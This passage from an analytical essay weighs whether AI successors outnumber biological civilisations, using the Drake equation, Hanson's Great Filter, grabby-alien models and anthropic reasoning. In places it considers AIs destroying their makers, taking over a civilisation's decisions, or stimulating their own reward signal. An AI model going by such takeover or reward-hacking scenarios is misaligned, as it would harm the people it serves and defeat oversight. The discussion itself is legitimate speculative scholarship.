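| Long-lived AI | 33% | 42% | 3% | 22% |

Without the rule, the base case is close to a tie, the equal-lifetimes scenario favours biological civilisations, and the long-lived scenario still clearly favours artificial ones. These results still support part of De Visscher's conclusion, that AIs predominate if they last long enough to make up for being harder to produce. The civilisation-years calculation leads to the same conclusion.

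De Visscher defends the rule by arguing that AIs would spread through space much faster than the species that made them. He imagines a species that sends out a self-replicating AI to find habitable planets and make them suitable for life. The AI would try to preserve itself to carry out this task, and to become more intelligent to preserve itself. Because an exploding star can cause destruction across many light years, it would send fast probes perhaps tens of thousands of light years away to set up copies of its knowledge. Later missions would fill in the space between. AI would then be almost everywhere and biological intelligence comparatively rare, even if many more biological civilisations had arisen. De Visscher calls this part of his paper "speculative at best".

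The Drake equation can't be used to test this defence, because it counts where civilisations begin and has no term for how far they spread. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) notes that the original version left out both interstellar migration and artificial beings. Wright and colleagues estimate that spreading could multiply the number of places with technology by up to ten billion in extreme cases. They point out that Earth is the only planet in the Solar System with detectable life, but machines already transmit from on or around Venus, Mars and Jupiter as well.

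If AIs spread and biological civilisations stay at home, AIs could easily overcome a hundredfold disadvantage. Each AI would need to occupy 100 times as many star systems as a biological civilisation, and more than 100 systems lie within a few dozen light years of the Sun. De Visscher's rule is therefore reasonable for AIs that expand, but it doesn't apply to quiet successors, which might remain in one system for a million years.

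Biological species might also spread. Wright and colleagues expect robots to spread more easily than human crews because robots need no life support, but they think people may overstate this advantage. A ship could carry frozen passengers, or it could carry genetic sequences in a computer and equipment to grow people from them on arrival. A species could also settle the Galaxy with self-replicating machines that it still controlled, as in Tipler's scenario.

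### The near-certain result for the universe

De Visscher's result for the universe depends even more on the rule. He counts the universe as artificial if it has more than one AI for every ten billion galaxies. In the scenario with equal lifetimes, biological civilisations outnumber AIs by about 100 to 1 overall, but 99.52 per cent of runs still count as artificial because almost every run has at least one AI somewhere.

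Faster spreading cannot justify the rule on this scale. Even at the speed of light, an AI that arose a billion years ago in a distant galaxy could have travelled only a billion light years, and most of the observable universe is much farther away. De Visscher accepts that the right scale for the comparison is somewhere between one galaxy and the whole observable universe.

The near-certainty also requires life to be fairly common. De Visscher excluded extremely low probabilities of life from his main scenarios because theories that need a universe much larger than the visible one are hard to test. When he made life far rarer, the whole visible universe was empty in about 70 per cent of runs, artificial in 25 per cent and biological in 5 per cent.

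## What the silent sky and our own position imply

If artificial successors were common and spread as fast as De Visscher imagines, astronomers might expect to see signs of them, but so far they have seen none. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* cites an infrared survey that looked for galaxies in which somebody had turned much of the starlight into waste heat and found no obvious case. Nobody has found an alien machine in the Solar System either, though few people have looked for one.

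How much this silence limits q depends on how many civilisations could have produced a successor before now and how many of those successors we would have noticed.

### Hanson's filter

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) expected life to spread through space as it has on Earth. Organisms have moved into every place they could use, and life can take hold somewhere new if only a few members of one species try it. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, its European competitors carried on. Most of our descendants might prefer to stay at home, but some would leave if their society let them act on different views. Even people absorbed in virtual reality would want more matter and energy for their computers, and distant sites in case of a local disaster. Hanson thought the colonists might be machine intelligences, artificial or uploaded, which could weigh less than a kilogram and copy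 themselves on arrival.

Hanson gave humanity's descendants more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting such an expansion within a million years. He thought it would then move at close to the speed of light and change whatever it reached, for example by surrounding stars with energy collectors. He doubted that advanced colonists would leave many regions as nature reserves, because each extra reserve would teach them less than the one before and they would have to guard it against poachers.

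Hanson listed nine stages from a suitable star system to expansion across space, and placed humanity at the eighth. As far as we can see, nothing around the billion trillion stars in our past has completed all nine, so at least one stage must be far harder than it looks. It may be an early one, such as the first cells, in which case life is very rare and humanity's prospects could be good. Or it may lie between our stage and expansion, in which case almost every civilisation like ours fails to expand. Nick Bostrom's *Where Are They?* describes the same two possibilities. Hanson thought that finding extraterrestrial life would probably be bad news, because each early stage that proves easy leaves more of the difficulty ahead of us.

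The premise about expansion is based on organisms that spread across one planet, where the next valley usually had air, water and food. Interstellar space has none of these. But Hanson's argument doesn't require most civilisations to cross it. If there have been millions of civilisations, we would see signs of them even if only a few had crossed.

### Why an expanding AI cannot be the filter

People who fear that AI will destroy humanity sometimes suggest that it has destroyed all other civilisations, which would explain the silent sky. Hanson rejected this in a short aside, writing that whatever disaster lies ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis took up the remark in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. An AI that kills its makers and spreads between the stars is itself lasting life that expands, so astronomers would still have something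 to see.

Suppose that a million civilisations reached our stage before us, that AI destroyed nine-tenths of them, and that one in a hundred of those AIs expanded visibly. The sky would then contain 9,000 expanding machine civilisations. Lewis concludes that anyone who holds the common belief that most of the filter lies ahead should doubt another common belief, that expanding AI is the main danger. Anyone who is confident in the second belief should think that very few civilisations ever reach our stage. The argument doesn't depend on the AI being hostile, since an AI that treated its makers kindly and then expanded would be just as visible.

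Lewis's title claims too much, though, because an AI can destroy its makers without expanding. In Garrett's 2024 scenario, a nuclear war destroys both people and machines. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a forum copy of Lewis's post, suggests that an AI might only stimulate its own reward signal and so have no use for resources outside its solar system. Either outcome could form part of the filter.

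Lewis also accepts that AI might be very dangerous to a species that already exists. If only one planet in 10^100 produced intelligent life, and that life had one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, the sky would be silent, but the silence would not be evidence that the species was safe.

### How tightly the silence limits succession

Let m be the expected number of earlier civilisations that were close enough and old enough for us to have noticed a visibly expanding successor by now. Let v be the chance that a durable successor expands visibly. The expected number of visible successors is then m × q × v. If civilisations arise and develop independently, the chance of seeing none is

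P(silence) = exp(−mqv)

Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, the silence has at least a 5 per cent chance only if mqv is no more than about 3.

m could be almost anything. On the most optimistic assumptions of Rahvar and Rouhani, the Galaxy has a million habitable planets and each produces a technological civilisation once, so m would be a million. If only one such planet in 100 million produces a civilisation, m is 0.01. The table shows the limits for several values of m, using the optimist's and pessimist's estimates of q from the earlier comparison.

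| Earlier civilisations in view (m) | Highest qv | Highest v if q is 0.55 | Highest v if q is 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 5 in a million | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | No limit |
| 10 | 30% | 54% | No limit |
| 0.01 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

If there were a million earlier civilisations, the silent sky sets a very low upper limit on q. But if the expected number is only 0.01, the chance of silence is 99 per cent even if every civilisation leaves a visible successor, so the silence is almost no evidence about q.

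The limit also applies only to the product of q and v, so a Galaxy where succession almost never happens looks the same from Earth as one where it always happens but the successors stay quiet.

### Uncertainty about earlier civilisations

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord tried to represent the uncertainty in the factors behind m. According to De Visscher, they first drew values for the Drake equation at random from published estimates, and about 30 per cent of the combinations left humanity alone in the Milky Way. When they used their own ranges instead, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was more than 30 per cent.

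Most of the spread in Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's own ranges comes from the origin of life. They let the expected number of origins per habitable planet vary around one, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because estimates of the probability that life begins differ by some 200 orders of magnitude. On a bell curve that wide, about 42 per cent of the probability falls below one origin per ten billion planets, and 34 per cent below one per 10^20.

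This uncertainty greatly weakens the case against common successors. Suppose someone thinks m is equally likely to be a million or 0.01. If half of all civilisations leave a visible successor, silence is practically impossible when m is a million and has a probability of 99.5 per cent when m is 0.01. The average is about 50 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if practically no civilisations leave one. The silence therefore only halves the odds that visible successors are common rather than almost nonexistent.

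More generally, it can't reduce those odds below the starting odds multiplied by the probability that earlier civilisations are very rare. Its larger effect is on m. Someone who still believes that half of civilisations leave a visible successor must conclude that there have almost certainly been hardly any civilisations.

Discovering a second, independent origin of life near Earth would change this, because it would rule out the values that make life astronomically rare. Even then, m could be small if language or cells with nuclei are unlikely to evolve.

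### The 5,000-year limit

Rahvar and Rouhani derive their upper limit on the lifetime of civilisations from the number in the Galaxy at any time:

N = (habitable planets) × f × L / (5 billion years)

where f is the chance that a habitable planet produces a technological civilisation, L is how long the civilisation lasts, and 5 billion years is how long they expect an Earth-like planet to support life. With a million planets and f equal to 1, N is L divided by 5,000 years. They treat humanity as the one civilisation present, require N to be no more than 1, and so get a limit of 5,000 years.

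The limit is inversely proportional to both the number of habitable planets and f. Rahvar and Rouhani allow for 100,000 to 10 million habitable planets, which gives limits from 50,000 years down to 500. Their choice to set f to 1 matters more. They justify it by arguing that the molecules of life are common in space and that evolution tends towards complexity, so an industrial species will eventually appear. On the hard-steps view, f might be one in a million or far less. Even at one in a thousand, the limit rises to 5 million years, which is longer than a successor needs to last to count as durable.

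The requirement that N be no more than 1 is also strict. If the Galaxy held one other civilisation on average, it would hold none 37 per cent of the time. An average of three, which corresponds to lifetimes of 15,000 years, would still leave a 5 per cent chance of none. Rahvar and Rouhani themselves say that lifetimes between 5,000 and about 100,000 years fit the silence, because two civilisations could exist at once and disappear before either found the other. Travelling between two of them at a tenth of the speed of light would typically take around 200,000 years.

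Their figures give a different limit for durable successors. If a new civilisation arises every 5,000 years and a share q of them leave successors that last a million years, about 200q successors exist at any time. If v is the chance that we would notice a successor while it lasted, the silence has at least a 5 per cent chance when qv is below 1.5 per cent. This limit is far looser than three in a million because it counts only successors that still exist and assumes that each lasts only a million years. An expanding successor could last much longer and leave traces of its work behind.

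### Loud civilisations and quiet ones

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Robin Hanson and three colleagues model "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, prevent others from arising there, and last until they meet each other.

Hanson and his colleagues began with the date at which humanity appeared. In the hard-steps model, the chance of completing n steps is proportional to the available time raised to the power n. Life is therefore a million times as likely to complete six steps on a planet that stays habitable ten times as long. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations ought to appear in the distant future, on planets around those stars. They calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are both fewer than three hard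 steps and no suitable planets that last 50 billion years.

Grabby civilisations would explain why humanity is so early, because anyone who sees an empty sky must have arisen before such civilisations filled the universe. The researchers estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. They estimate how often grabby civilisations arise by assuming that humanity's date is typical of their starting dates, and how fast they expand from our not seeing any.

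On these estimates, grabby civilisations already occupy 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

With civilisations spaced so widely, our Galaxy is unlikely to contain others unless quiet ones are enormously more numerous. Let p be the chance that a quiet civilisation becomes grabby, and suppose quiet ones last a million years on average. The table gives the researchers' calculated values of p.

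| For us to expect at least one other quiet civilisation | p must be below about | Quiet civilisations per grabby one |
|---|---|---|
| Active at a place and time that we could be seeing now | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| At any time in our Galaxy's past | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| In our Galaxy today | 1 in 10 million | 10 million |

The value of qv can't exceed p, because visible AI successors are one kind of grabby civilisation. If the Galaxy has another civilisation today, fewer than one in 10 million civilisations leave a visible AI successor. If humanity is alone, p could be close to 1, and civilisations could arise extremely rarely but normally leave a visible successor. This is the same trade-off between m and qv as before, expressed as a ratio.

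The model is weak evidence that expanding successors exist. It assumes that grabby civilisations arise and last, and it would work equally well if they were biological. The main evidence for such civilisations is that humanity appeared early, which may have a simpler explanation. Planets around small stars might be unsuitable for advanced life because of flares, or because one side always faces the star, in which case our timing may not be unusual. Hanson and his colleagues reply that such explanations assume that advanced life can arise only in conditions much like Earth's.

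They also consider that grabby civilisations may change their regions too subtly for anyone to have noticed. Astronomers could test this by looking for the borders of these regions, which would appear as long circular arcs across the sky.

### Expansion close to the speed of light

Some readers discussing *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* think successors could be common but unseen if they expand fast enough. At 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, colonists from the far side of the Galaxy, 100,000 light years away, would arrive only about 100 years after the light from their departure. A young civilisation would almost always see an empty sky until shortly before the colonists reached it.

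Colonists moving at a fraction s of the speed of light fill s³ times the volume that their light fills in the same time. If expansions start evenly across space and time, the share of those visible to us that have not yet reached us is therefore 1 − s³.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Share of expansions visible before arrival |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 75% | 58% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 99% | 3% |
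| 99.9% | 0.3% |

Suppose we expect ten expansions at 99.9 per cent of light speed to have started where their light could have reached us. On average, only 0.03 of them would be visible without having reached us, so a planet that nobody has reached would have a 97 per cent chance of an empty sky. But the chance that nobody has reached it would be about one in 21,000. The overall probability of silence is still exp(−10), the same as for slow colonists, because higher speed only means that more of the ten should have reached and removed us rather than being visible from a distance.

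Whether our own survival should count as evidence is disputed. One argument is that the empty sky is unsurprising, because observers can only find themselves on planets that survived. The opposing argument is that if expansion were common and fast, nearly all civilisations under empty skies would have arisen much earlier than ours, before the available planets were taken. The Galaxy contains many stars billions of years older than the Sun, so humanity is late by this comparison. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* calls humanity early, which can also be correct, because it compares us with civilisations that might arise over the next several trillion years.

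Even if we take our survival for granted, fast expansion can hide only a limited number of successors. At 99.9 per cent of light speed, a thousand expansions would leave about three visible, and a million would leave about 3,000. Nobody knows how to stop a probe travelling at that speed, and several of the readers suspect that interstellar dust would destroy it on the way.

### Machines with no reason to be seen

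De Visscher thinks successors are common but not interested in us. A machine intelligence would see a biological species as neither a threat nor a resource. It would spread its equipment thinly and waste nothing on signals that outsiders could pick up, so it would be hard to detect even if it made no effort to hide. He compares this to the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens deliberately leave us alone. That hypothesis fails if a single species breaks the rule. De Visscher answers that AIs would merge whenever they met, so none would be left to act on its own.

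Merging could remove only rogue AIs that had already met the network, and until then they could expand visibly. It also requires two AIs with different goals to agree on the merged AI's goals. The efficient AIs that De Visscher describes would still give off heat, because all the energy a computer uses eventually leaves it as heat. Greater efficiency reduces the heat from each calculation, but De Visscher also expects these AIs to keep increasing their intelligence, and they could use the saved energy for more calculations.

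Sergey Popov proposed another reason why civilisations might not settle the Galaxy in a Russian article of May 2026, which Sergey Ivliev discusses in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Popov suggested that as civilisations become too complicated for their members to manage, AI takes over more of their decisions. If the main motives for settling the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI will have no reason to do so.

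Ivliev agrees about prestige, but argues that what is rational depends on an AI's goals. An AI that wants to preserve life or knowledge has a good reason to keep copies near other stars. It could also do so cheaply. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in half a day. Sending one to each of the 10,000 or so stars within 100 light years would take only one launch a year for 10,000 years. He expresses the choice as

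pV > c

Here p is the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys everything at home, V is the value the civilisation puts on its survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the probes. Since c is tiny, almost any positive p and V justify sending the probes.

The inequality leaves out two risks. A probe might not work as a backup, particularly if it carries an archive but no means of rebuilding an industry. A working copy might also develop different goals and return as a rival. If r is the chance that the backup works and h is the expected harm from rivals, the condition becomes rpV > c + h. An AI could therefore rationally stay at home if it considered its own distant copies a greater danger than exploding stars.

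Ivliev expects the probes to be small, use little energy and lie dormant for long periods, so his argument predicts expansion that we might not notice. He nevertheless treats the absence of alien artefacts as a sign that no civilisation near enough to reach us ever expanded in this way. At present this is weak evidence. If past exploration had only a 1 per cent chance of finding a small inactive probe in the Solar System, the failure to find one would reduce the probability that one is there by less than 1 per cent of its original value. Thorough searches of the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits would provide much stronger evidence.

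*Blink and you'll miss it* explains the silence through the pace of technical change. In Garrett's model, our instruments can pick up a technology only between a lower level of development, K_min, and an upper one, K_max. If technology grows exponentially at a rate α, a civilisation stays detectable for

τ = (1/α) × ln(K_max / K_min)

Garrett sets the upper level a million times above the lower one, or about 20 doublings. A civilisation whose technology doubles every 100 years is then detectable for about 2,000 years. Doubling every 25 years gives 500 years, and doubling every five gives 100. An AI that doubled its technology every year would be detectable for about 20 years. At the optimistic rate of one new civilisation per century, the Galaxy would then contain an average of 0.2 detectable civilisations at a time, and the chance of detecting none would be 82 per cent.

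A few slow civilisations could undo this. If 1 per cent of civilisations double their technology every century and the rest every year, the slow ones account for half of the total detectable time. Garrett mentions this bias, and adds that expensive infrastructure could keep old technology in use. The window also applies to a particular class of technology, such as radio. An AI that gave up radio for something we cannot detect would still be conspicuous if it enclosed stars or mined the asteroid belt, and Garrett recommends searching for waste heat. His model is a good explanation for why we have heard no signals, but it does little to explain the absence of colonists.

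### Must every successor stay quiet?

Suppose there have been a million earlier civilisations and 1 per cent of them left durable successors. If each of those 10,000 successors had a 99.9 per cent chance of staying quiet, we would expect ten to be visible, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. For that chance to reach even 5 per cent, the expected number visible would have to fall to about three. Indifference, thrift and a dislike of empires could each keep most machines out of sight, but none of them seems likely to keep 9,997 in 10,000 hidden. Ivliev similarly calls universal refusal a strong assumption.

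A physical obstacle is different because it applies to everyone at once. One reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggests that the smallest self-sustaining industry may be too heavy to fit into a starship. The metallurgist's doubts about self-replicating probes support the same conclusion. If so, nobody expands between the stars, however many civilisations there are. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such an obstacle, there is at least a 10 per cent chance of a silent sky, whatever the values of m and q. The formula exp(−mqv) leaves this out because it treats v as a known number that applies to each successor separately.

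Another shared cause would be an older civilisation that stopped all the others. The same discussion includes a scenario in which the first civilisation in the Galaxy has buried outposts on every planet and destroys any species about to spread. This explanation requires only one civilisation to have unusual motives. But that civilisation would have to occupy the whole Galaxy for millions of years without leaving a trace we could recognise, and stop every species that tried to spread.

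If interstellar expansion is impossible or nearly so, v is close to zero and the silence puts almost no limit on q. Artificial societies could have outlived their makers around one star in a thousand, and our surveys would probably have missed them if they used modest amounts of energy.

### Counting ourselves among the observers

The arguments so far start from what we see in the sky. Hanson kept his argument separate from those of Gott and the philosopher John Leslie, who reason from our position among all the people who will ever live. Combining the two kinds of argument requires a rule for how our own existence should affect our beliefs, such as the self-sampling assumption or the self-indication assumption. These two assumptions lead to very different conclusions, as they do for evolved intelligence.

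Self-sampling treats us as randomly chosen from a group of observers, called the reference class, but doesn't specify who belongs to it. Self-indication in effect weights each hypothesis by the number of observers who would find themselves in our situation.

Self-indication supports a gloomy argument associated with Katja Grace, whose longer discussion of AI and the filter Lewis recommends. Compare two hypotheses:

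| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that reach our stage | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 |
| Civilisations at our stage that expand visibly | 1 in 2 | 5 in a billion |
| Planets that produce a visible expansion | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 2 billion |

The early and late filters predict the same silence. But with the late filter, 100 million times as many civilisations reach our stage, so the self-indication assumption multiplies its odds relative to the early filter by 100 million. Humanity would then have almost no chance of starting a visible expansion.

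The argument doesn't identify what prevents the expansion. War might end nearly every civilisation, people might keep their machines under control for good, or nearly every civilisation might leave a durable successor that never travels far. So although self-indication favours a low qv, q could still be high.

Self-sampling has no such effect if the reference class contains only people at our stage, because everyone in that class is at our stage on either hypothesis. The objection to self-indication that Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged also applies here.

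One reply is that self-indication supports the opposite conclusion if expanding civilisations run enough simulations. Suppose one universe has a late filter, so a billion civilisations reach our stage and none expands. In a second universe, only a thousand reach our stage, but one of them expands and runs a trillion detailed simulations of civilisations like ours. Simulated people would see what we see, so self-indication favours the second universe by a factor of about a thousand. Almost everyone who sees an empty sky in that universe would be simulated, and a simulated empty sky is no evidence about the real one.

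This reply works only if successors want to run so many simulations and the simulated people have experiences of their own. There is no evidence for either. Still, the reply shows that the conclusion about a late filter depends on assuming that no observers like us are simulated.

These rules also affect the dispute about fast expansion. Self-indication weights each hypothesis by the number of observers on planets that nobody has reached, so a hypothesis becomes less likely if it leaves few such planets. Self-sampling among young civilisations does not count an empty sky against fast expansion, since most young civilisations would see one, but it does count a late date against it. The reader who raised this objection in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* concludes that fast expansion fails to explain the silence under either rule.

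### Why are we not machines?

Another reader in that discussion asks why we don't live in a spacefaring civilisation if such civilisations have filled the Galaxy with observers. The question is especially awkward for anyone who thinks most minds are artificial.

Suppose that each technological species has 100 billion biological members over its history, and that one species in a hundred leaves a successor with 10^20 minds over its lifetime. There are then an average of 10^18 machine minds per species, so about one mind in 10 million is biological. Under self-sampling, with machines in the reference class, finding ourselves to be biological would lower the odds of this hypothesis by a factor of 10 million relative to one on which successors never arise.

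That result depends on several assumptions about who belongs in the reference class, and there is no agreed principle for deciding this. Machines belong only if they are observers, and if they aren't conscious, we could not have been one of them. Even if they are conscious, someone might restrict the class to people who don't yet know whether their species will have a successor, and we would then be ordinary members however many machines came later.

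Under the self-indication assumption, our being biological is no evidence about q. The hypothesis with successors has 10 million times as many observers, because it includes machine minds, and the assumption favours it by that factor. But under that hypothesis an observer is also 10 million times less likely to be biological, so the two effects cancel. Anyone who accepts the assumption also has to address its argument for a late filter.

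The calculation also depends on how many minds a successor contains, which the succession probability does not determine. A successor might last a million years but consist of only a thousand very large, long-lived minds. If one species in a hundred left such a successor, there would be ten machine minds for every 100 billion biological people. Even if machines made up nearly all civilisation-years, it would then be unsurprising to find ourselves among the people who came before them.
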